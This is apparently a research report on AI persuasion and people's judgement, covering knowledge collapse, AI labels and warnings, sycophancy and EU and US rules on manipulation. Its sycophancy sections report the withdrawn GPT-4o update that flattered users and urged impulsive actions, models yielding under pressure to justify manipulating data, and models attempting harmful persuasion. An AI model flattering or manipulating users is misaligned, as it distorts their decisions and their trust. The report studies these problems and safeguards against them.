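In the model, the homeowner needs both general knowledge, such as how well heat pumps work in old houses, and specific knowledge about her own house to make a good decision. When she researches the question, she learns about her house and adds a little to general knowledge, for instance by posting her results on a forum. But she does the research only for her own benefit, because her contribution to general knowledge is too small to affect her.

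A homeowner who can get AI advice on what suits her house has less reason to do the research herself. She is better off, because she gets a good answer with less effort. But if everyone does less research, people add less to general knowledge. That knowledge goes out of date as technology and prices change, so it shrinks unless people keep renewing it.

The model measures general knowledge by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of people's uncertainty. Suppose the variance is 0.2, so the precision is 5. This year's research raises the precision from 5 to 10, which lowers the variance to 0.1. Changes in the world then add 0.1 to the variance, so next year starts at 0.2 again and the stock of knowledge is stable.

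If AI advice halves the amount of research, research adds only 2.5 to the precision. The variance falls to 1/7.5, or 0.13, then rises to 0.23, so the precision drops from 5 to 4.3. If people kept doing this much research every year, the precision would settle at about 3.9. But in the model, specific knowledge is less useful when general knowledge is poor, so as general knowledge shrinks, people have even less reason to do research, and general knowledge shrinks further.

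Whether this decline stops depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort changes when its reward changes by 1%. When little general knowledge is left, halving it reduces the reward for effort by about 30% and cuts the effort needed to maintain the remaining knowledge to a quarter. With an elasticity of 4, the lower reward also cuts people's effort to a quarter (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.25), which is just enough. With an elasticity of 6, it cuts their effort to an eighth, which is too little, and general knowledge falls towards zero. Acemoglu and colleagues call this "knowledge collapse".

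If the elasticity is above 4 and AI is moderately accurate, a society that starts with enough general knowledge keeps it, while one that starts with too little loses it all. If AI is accurate enough, every society loses it. If the elasticity is below 4, general knowledge does not collapse, but more accurate AI still reduces it. In both cases, people can be better off in the long run with moderately accurate AI than with very accurate AI. Better sharing of what people learn always helps. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) explains that required training also makes collapse less likely, because people keep learning even when AI gives them less reason to.

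### Doubts about the model and how to test it

The result depends on several assumptions that may be wrong. The main version of the model assumes that AI produces no general knowledge. This is already untrue in mathematics, where AI systems have proved new theorems and computers can check the proofs. The assumption is more plausible where checking is slow, as with the performance of heat pumps in old houses. Acemoglu and colleagues also tested a version in which AI adds some general knowledge. In that version, the stock of general knowledge never falls to zero, but more accurate advice still lowers it.

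A second assumption is that specific advice is worthless to someone without general knowledge. This is implausible for many everyday decisions. If an AI correctly tells the homeowner to insulate her loft before buying a heat pump, she can benefit without knowing anything about heat pumps. If specific advice has some value by itself, losing general knowledge would do less damage than the model predicts.

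The model also leaves out the ways older people pass on what they know. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the people in each generation are identical and that generations do not overlap. In real life, an engineer who learned her trade before AI may teach younger colleagues for decades. This could slow the decline, but it might only delay it if those colleagues never learn enough to teach others.

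*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) points out that nobody has measured the most important unknown, the elasticity of effort, which is how strongly effort responds to its reward. An elasticity above 4 implies that people are extremely responsive, since halving the reward would cut effort to less than a sixteenth of its original level. The experiments with students and programmers fit the idea that AI can replace effort, but did not measure how effort changes as AI becomes more accurate.

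Some evidence suggests that people now share less in public. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* reports that knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, has fallen by 25%. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a similar decline in reading and writing on Wikipedia for subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. But less activity doesn't necessarily mean less knowledge, because Stack Overflow loses little of value if programmers now ask a chatbot the questions that others have already answered many times.

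A direct test would randomly give some groups of workers more accurate AI advice than others and measure how much time they spend learning, which would provide an estimate of the elasticity. Researchers would then count how many correct and useful new solutions each group adds to a shared record. Finally, they could give newcomers the different groups' records and compare their decisions on unfamiliar problems. If workers with more accurate AI learned less but added just as many useful solutions, the model would be right that accurate advice reduces learning but wrong that less learning reduces what workers add to shared knowledge. If newcomers who had a smaller record did just as well with AI advice, general knowledge would matter less than the model assumes.

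## Which safeguards protect people's judgement when tested?

A good safeguard should protect people from an AI's mistakes and slants without making them less receptive to accurate information. Suppose a chatbot argues for true conclusions in 80 of 100 conversations and for false ones in the other 20, and always moves people 10 points towards its position. On average, they end up 6 points closer to the truth (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10). A warning that halves all persuasion cuts this benefit to 3 points, while one that halves only the persuasion towards falsehoods raises it to 7. The blanket warning helps only if the chatbot argues for falsehoods more often than for truths, as a fraudster's chatbot would.

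Safeguards therefore need to improve discrimination, meaning how well people tell good claims and advice from bad. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) measure this by the gap between how strongly people believe true claims and how strongly they believe false ones. They point out that people already doubt true news more than they believe false news, so making everyone more sceptical can do harm.

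### Labels on messages

The least intrusive safeguard is a label saying that AI wrote a message. It could make people distrust the source or read the argument more critically. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested such labels in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans an argument by GPT-4o about one of four little-discussed policies, such as paying college athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model wrote it, told others that a human policy expert did, and did not tell the rest who wrote it.

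Support for the policies shifted by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed that shift by only 0.1 points compared with no label, with a margin of error of just under 2 points either way. People had noticed the label, since 94.6% of those who saw it believed an AI was the author. The label also made no significant difference to how accurate they thought the argument was or how willing they were to share it. The word "expert" in the label may have offset some distrust of AI. The researchers had corrected any factual errors in the arguments, so even a label that made them less persuasive would not necessarily have improved anyone's judgement.

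Earlier studies of AI labels gave mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people judged identical arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI as the author, and others that found little or no penalty. However, people may call an argument unpersuasive and still be swayed by it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) measured both perceived accuracy and policy support in an experiment in which 3,861 British adults read an article about a universal basic income. An AI label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale but did not change support for the policy. This drop was similar whether the article gave one side of the debate or both, so the label did not help readers spot a one-sided case.

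Labels can have a larger effect when they warn of a specific danger. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on misleading AI-generated images with 7,579 Americans. In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief in what the image implied by 0.14 standard deviations, and a "manipulated" label reduced it by 0.27. But all the images were misleading, so the experiments didn't test whether the labels would also make people doubt honest ones. The paper cites earlier research in which AI labels lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. Labelling only misleading images avoids this problem, but a fact-checker must first identify them.

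Putting warnings on only some content also makes the rest seem more credible, even to people who know how the labelling works, according to research reviewed in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026).

Labels still give people information they would otherwise lack. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, 39% of the people who saw no label thought a human had written the argument, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025) suggests that labels may help people make more informed decisions but need to be combined with other safeguards. Labels might also discourage some uses of AI, since people think worse of campaigns that contact them through a chatbot.

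### Warnings and lessons

A warning can do more than a label by explaining how an AI might mislead. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. It explained that AI models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

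In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. The models argued against people's initial views, or for a randomly chosen side if people started near the middle. The control groups had the same conversations without a warning.

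Across both experiments, the warning reduced the change in people's views by 48% (margin of error 37% to 60%), or an average of about 2 points on a 0-100 scale. Also telling some people in the second experiment which side the AI would take gave no significant extra protection. Trust in generative AI as a whole did not fall significantly.

The 48% figure may understate how much the warning protected people. The AI usually argued against their first answers, so part of the change was probably extreme ratings moving back towards the middle on their own, which no warning about AI can prevent.

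The experiments did not compare accurate arguments with misleading ones, so they can't show whether the warning helped people tell the two apart. Every model had instructions to persuade, so suspicion was always justified. The same warning above an ordinary chatbot might also weaken the effect of good medical advice. Stable trust in AI doesn't rule this out, because people can trust AI in general and still discount everything it says in one conversation. Orchinik and Rand leave the question to future research.

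In *Just the Facts*, telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds did not substantially weaken its effect on their conspiracy beliefs. People who expect persuasion may still accept strong evidence while resisting a one-sided political case. But the notice did not describe how an AI might mislead, and that difference in wording could also explain the result. Warnings gave people no protection against slanted writing assistants.

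Longer lessons have the same problem. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had people play a game as a language model going through training, while a control group watched a video about the history of AI. All 274 participants then met an AI that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money for no stated purpose (the scam), or recommended a hotel. The game lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%, but it made both the charity request and the scam less successful. Among people who paid, those who had played the game gave more to the charity and less to the scammer than the control group did. This might mean the game helped people tell the two requests apart, but the comparison is between small groups that had already decided to pay.

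Guo and colleagues directly measured how well people tell true claims from false ones. They taught some participants 13 persuasion strategies common in misinformation, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority, and reminded them that a persuasive style doesn't make a claim false. Other participants received one of three partial or alternative briefings, or none. All 749 participants, who were American, then rated the believability of 20 claims from 1 to 7.

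The full briefing widened the gap in belief between true and false claims by 0.23 points, which was not statistically significant. It widened the gap by 0.42 points for unfamiliar claims, with a margin of error from 0.03 to 0.80, and made almost no difference for familiar ones. Average belief in true claims was practically the same with every briefing, so the full briefing did not make people cynical.

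The reminder may be essential. Guo and colleagues tested the lesson on simulated Americans played by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without the reminder, the simulated Americans became more doubtful of true claims and worse at telling true claims from false ones. With it, they got better at telling them apart. Simulated people are a poor guide to real ones, but the result shows how a lesson about manipulation can lead to a general distrust of rhetoric.

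### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Another safeguard is to make people think before they see the AI's recommendation. If the homeowner first writes down her own estimate of a heat pump's running costs, a very different figure from the chatbot gives her a reason to check both. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing, a term that also covers delaying the AI's answer or showing it only on request.

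Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that these designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did. But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) recounts that people tended to find the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome. Newer results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study with 373 participants in which three such designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. They failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may be the most likely to accept an AI's answer unchecked. A design can also reduce overreliance and still lower people's scores, if it makes them reject more additional right answers than wrong ones.

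Committing to an answer doesn't always make people hold on to it. In Anthropic's experiment, data analysts who had already stated a preference still switched more often than not when the agent argued for the other option. An early answer can also give a sycophantic chatbot something to agree with, so it is probably safer to write the answer down than to tell the chatbot.

### Accuracy rules and refusals

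Safeguards built into the model require no effort from the user. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, instructing the model to use only accurate arguments weakened its case for the theories far more than its case against them. The researchers present this as a proof of concept, because an operator who wants to mislead people can leave the instruction out.

A trained reluctance to promote falsehoods, like GPT-5.2's, is harder for an operator to remove. But it depends on the model identifying false claims correctly, and a model that mistakes a true claim for a conspiracy theory will argue people out of a correct belief.

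### Reducing sycophancy

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it was sycophantic, a problem the company had missed before release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they seem to have weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy.

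OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions. It finished releasing the update on April 25. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

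OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when users like the model. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better signal than a quick thumbs-up, but it doesn't measure judgement, because someone can be satisfied for years with a chatbot that confirms their mistakes.

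Current models give in when users press them. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, had a simulated user press eight models over five messages to, for example, justify manipulating test data. The models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the 390 scenarios. Nearly all the failures came after the first reply, so a test with a single question would have missed them.

The researchers designed these scenarios to be difficult, so the rates don't show how common sycophancy is in ordinary use. Anthropic studied real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic used the findings in training Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview.

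Pulipaka and colleagues also tested instructions against sycophancy. In the table, "cold" replies are those that ignored or misrepresented what the user had shared about their feelings or situation. The researchers measured coldness in 110 separate scenarios.

| Instructions | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold | GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra: cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
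| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Put accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Combine accuracy with warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

The accuracy-first instruction nearly eliminated sycophancy but made replies colder, which could lead users to switch to a more flattering chatbot. The combined instruction avoided most of this coldness, though the researchers had tuned it to do well on their own test. All the models still changed their position when the user supplied good evidence, so the instructions do not seem to have made them too resistant to correction.

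Progress through training is less clear. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that average sycophancy scores rose from 1.43 in Gemini 2.0 models to 1.83 in Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in Gemini 3.0. Conlon and Schwardmann also found no clear trend across companies. Simply making models disagree more would not solve the problem either, since random examples helped people more than contradictory ones in the number puzzle.

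### Corrections and second sources

Correcting an AI's false claims after a conversation can help people who have already changed their minds, as it did in the conspiracy experiments. When the AI had argued against a conspiracy theory, the correction left most people's new doubts in place. People therefore did not reject everything the AI had told them. But outside an experiment, such a correction may come late or not at all.

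Guo and colleagues note that independent fact-checks are effective but usually arrive after a claim has spread and deal with one claim at a time. Fact-checks also can't easily counter an argument that draws a false conclusion from true claims.

Prompt feedback most clearly helped people tell good advisers from bad ones. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who learned the right answer after each conversation later followed a reliable assistant 67% of the time and an unreliable one 21% of the time. People who got no feedback followed the unreliable assistant at least as often as the reliable one. But even with feedback, an assistant that had been right four times in a row could still talk people into a wrong answer on the fifth question. They had learned which assistant to trust, but not how to judge its next argument. Prompt feedback is also unavailable for many decisions, such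 as whether to end a relationship.

Without an answer key, people can ask a second source. Suppose two chatbots each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. They will both be right on 64 of 100 questions and both wrong on 4, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time (64 out of 68). If they always make the same mistakes, they are right only 80% of the time when they agree, the same as either chatbot alone. Real chatbots probably fall somewhere in between, because they learn from much of the same text and can make the same mistakes. The homeowner would therefore learn more by showing the chatbot's estimate to a heating engineer who has seen her draughty walls than by asking another chatbot.

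## What do laws and AI companies require?

Laws and company policies limit how developers train chatbots and what operators can tell them to do. Users can look for a second source, but they can't change either of these things. The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation and requires providers of many AI systems to tell users they are dealing with AI. In the United States, much more depends on state laws and companies' own policies.

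### The EU ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act prohibits anyone from selling, supplying or using an AI system when four conditions are all met. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These techniques materially distort someone's behaviour, or aim to. They do so by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to decide something they otherwise would not have. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

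The European Commission explained these elements in non-binding guidelines in February 2025 (Pingen, 2025, *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). Subliminal techniques work outside a person's awareness, for example through images that flash by too quickly to notice. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases or vulnerabilities, and can count as manipulative even if the person notices them but can't resist. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information.

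The law can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. The Commission notes that a model may learn to manipulate from its training data or from human feedback, so a sycophantic chatbot could in principle break the law if it led someone into serious harm. Occasional made-up facts may not count as deception if the company has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

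To judge whether a technique distorts behaviour, authorities consider its probable effect on an average member of the group it affects. If the manipulation is highly personalised, they can consider its effect on a particular individual instead. The Commission also draws on consumer law, under which even accurate information can mislead if the way it is presented distorts a consumer's decision. This could matter for a chatbot that recommends a heat pump and leaves out the running costs.

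Two hypothetical cases show how the elements fit together. In the first, a manufacturer secretly runs a chatbot that poses as an independent energy adviser, and uses it to sell a homeowner in the EU a gas heater that the manufacturer knows leaks carbon monoxide. In the second, another chatbot tells her that it is an AI working for a political party, then argues the party's case with accurate facts.

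| Element | Covert heater seller | Open party advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Deceptive: it hides its employer and the danger | None of the banned kinds |
| Distorted behaviour | She buys a heater she would have refused | She may vote differently, but nothing has distorted her choice |
| Impaired decision | She lacks the facts she most needs | She knows who is arguing and can look for the other side |
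| Significant harm | Poisoning is reasonably likely | None of the kinds the Commission describes |

The ban would very probably cover the heater seller and not the party. But if the heater were safe and cost €100 a year more to run than she expected, the harm might not be significant enough for the ban to apply, even though the chatbot deceived her just as much. EU consumer law could still apply, because it doesn't require significant harm.

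If the party's chatbot lied about a rival's record, it would be using a deceptive technique. A prosecutor would still have to show significant harm. A vote cast for bad reasons is not obviously a physical, psychological or financial injury, though the Commission says broader harms to society can compound such injuries. Separate EU rules on political advertising require disclosure and allow online targeting with personal data only if the person supplied the data and explicitly agreed to this use.

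The Commission considers how many people are harmed, but it also says that the effect on each individual must be significant. The ban therefore probably doesn't cover a widely used chatbot that shifts each user by a point or less, even though that danger matters a great deal in elections.

National authorities enforce the ban and take complaints from anyone affected. They can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says authorities should interpret the ban narrowly, because violations interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the Act's highest fines.

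### Disclosure and the code of practice

Article 50 sets lighter duties that apply whether or not anyone is harmed. Providers must design chatbots so people know they are dealing with an AI, and must mark AI-generated content so software can detect it. Those who use AI to make deepfakes, or to write published text on matters of public interest, must label the result. Usercentrics, a company that sells compliance software, notes that text is exempt if a person reviews it before publication.

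The 2026 Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, hardly changed these dates. The law firm COBALT reports that the Omnibus came into force on July 27 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but that Article 50 still applied from August 2. The exception was the duty to mark AI-generated content, for which Usercentrics gives a deadline of December 2, 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms that the duties themselves stayed the same. The December deadline has passed, so all the main duties now apply.

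Since August, breaking Article 50 or the Act's rules on general-purpose models can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. ComplianceHub.Wiki reports that both the Commission's AI Office and national authorities can impose such fines.

Under these duties, a user learns that she is talking to an AI, but not who pays for it or which side it has been told to take. In experiments, knowing that an AI wrote a message did little to reduce its effect. The heater seller could comply with Article 50 by saying that it is an AI, and still pose as independent.

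The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. Companies that sign it agree to assess "systemic risks", including harmful manipulation, and keep them at an acceptable level, but the code leaves them a lot of discretion. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary of how it follows the code, describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including through influence operations and election interference. The company sets out tiers of increasingly dangerous abilities for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but not for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

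Monitoring can catch a government running hundreds of fake accounts. It is much less likely to show that a chatbot is gradually changing its users' opinions, because detecting that would require a control group.

### Rules in the United States

Most US states don't require campaigns to tell voters when they are texting with an AI, CBS News reports. When CBS journalists tried a demonstration chatbot from Convos.ai, it introduced itself as "an Agent from the Trump 2024 team", which a voter could easily take to mean a person. In another demonstration, the journalists asked the chatbot whether it was a campaign worker, and it called itself a digital assistant. Ace Parsi's campaign in West Virginia says it tells voters at the start that they are texting with an AI.

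Even a chatbot that clearly discloses it is automated may not disclose that a person is watching the conversation. One woman told a chatbot that had identified itself as a digital assistant about coming to terms with her parents' racism, and said she had never shared this with anyone. Marty Santalucia, whose firm trains such chatbots, was watching the conversation live.

A California law in force since 2019 forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The law applies to automated online accounts, so it may not cover text messages. A newer California law, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

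California also makes developers of frontier models publish how they manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI wrote its framework partly to comply with this law. The framework refers to incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and few cases of persuasion would do that much harm.

The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a bill in Congress, would ban people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates. OpenAI supports the bill in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). As OpenAI describes it, the bill targets deceptive content, so it would not stop a campaign's chatbot from making honest arguments.

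### What companies test and forbid

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the severe risks it tracks. The current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm as a result. The company compares that harm with what would be expected in a world without generative AI, and describes the threshold as exploratory.

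Google DeepMind sets a lower "alert threshold" to get an early warning. When a model reaches it, the company assesses the model more closely and draws up a response plan. If the model reaches the full threshold, the company must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing it to the public, based partly on a written safety case. Precautions could include further training, monitoring and action against abusive accounts. But the company may also consider whether rivals have already released equally capable models with weaker protections, so one developer's lower standard can make another's release easier to justify.

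Google DeepMind (2026) describes how it tests for manipulation, using the design that Akbulut and colleagues applied to Gemini 3 Pro. Researchers measure how far the model changes people's beliefs and behaviour (efficacy) and how often it uses manipulative techniques (propensity). The two did not consistently rise together in those experiments.

It is harder to judge whether such results meet the threshold, which has no numerical definition. A shift of 13 points after one conversation, like the one in the contest with debaters and canvassers, is substantial by most standards, but changing their minds about a British policy proposal did not severely harm the participants.

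OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Persuasion had been one of four risks in the original version, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria, and argued that many of its dangers need society-wide solutions. The last criterion is probably the hardest for persuasion to meet, since people can usually correct a false belief.

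In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI did not even keep persuasion as a subject for further research. He thinks defending only against dangers one can describe in detail is bound to fail. The definition, based on deaths and dollars, also leaves out damage to an election or to people's ability to judge for themselves.

OpenAI now relies mainly on rules for its customers. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective from November 20, forbid using its services to manipulate or deceive people, to campaign or lobby, or to interfere in elections. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* still allow a campaign to use ChatGPT to draft a speech or summarise a poll, but not to run a public chatbot, choose which voters get which message, or write individualised messages, even if a person checks each one. The company says it wants to give society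 more time to adapt.

OpenAI's ban on campaign chatbots probably matters more than its ban on individualised messages, because in experiments conversation adds more to persuasion than targeting does. But OpenAI's rules apply only to its own customers, so a campaign can switch to another company's model or train an open one itself.

Anthropic has published studies of sycophancy and distorted beliefs in real conversations, and of how its agents influence analysts. These studies measure effects in use or in tests, but they do not set a limit that a model must stay below before release.

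Outside researchers have compared companies on whether their models will try to persuade someone of something harmful when asked. FAR.AI, a research group, introduced this test in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, with examples such as promoting terrorism. Its follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, reports that in August 2025 even the most cautious model tried in about a quarter of cases on clearly harmful topics. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which came later, almost never tried, while Google's Gemini got worse. Google had a formal threshold for manipulation and OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework, so a published framework is a poor guide to how a model behaves.

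### Should governments regulate persuasion?

The argument for regulation is that it protects people's autonomy. The Commission argues that manipulation can reduce people to tools for someone else's ends, and people who don't notice it can't protect themselves. Competition may not protect them either, since people rated a one-sided chatbot as unbiased when it agreed with them.

Others worry that regulating chatbots would restrict political speech. Chatbots persuade largely by giving reasons and evidence, which is what a free society wants from political argument. A law against very persuasive chatbots would restrict some of the best arguments along with the worst. If the law instead targeted false claims, officials would have to decide what is true during a campaign, and they could favour their own side. In the US, the First Amendment protects political speech, including much that is false,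 so such a law could be challenged in court.

Manipulation is also hard to prove. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 users buy a risky investment, and a fair comparison shows that 80 would have bought it anyway. The chatbot caused 20 of the 100 purchases, but nobody can tell which 20, so there is only a 20% chance that it changed any given buyer's decision. The AI Act eases this problem by requiring only a plausible causal link and reasonably likely harm. Regulators would still need a comparison group, and usually only the company can create one.

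If governments do little, developers decide what their models will argue for. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories, while three rival models mostly agreed to. OpenAI can bar campaigns from running chatbots on its models and grant selected partners exceptions to its rules. These decisions may be sensible, but voters did not choose the people who make them. Companies don't have full discretion in the EU, where the Commission expects providers to build in safeguards against foreseeable manipulation and to exclude banned uses in their terms.

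Governments could avoid some of these difficulties by regulating things that are easier to check than manipulation. For example, they could require a chatbot's operator to tell users who it is and whether the chatbot has instructions to favour a product or party. An inspector could check for such instructions by reading the system prompt, without deciding which political claims are true, and the homeowner would know that a heater manufacturer runs her energy adviser. These disclosures would not reveal a slant that comes from training. OpenAI says it tests its models for political bias. The Princeton audits of ChatGPT's answers before and after the midterms show that outsiders can test for bias too, if they have access to the same service that the public uses.
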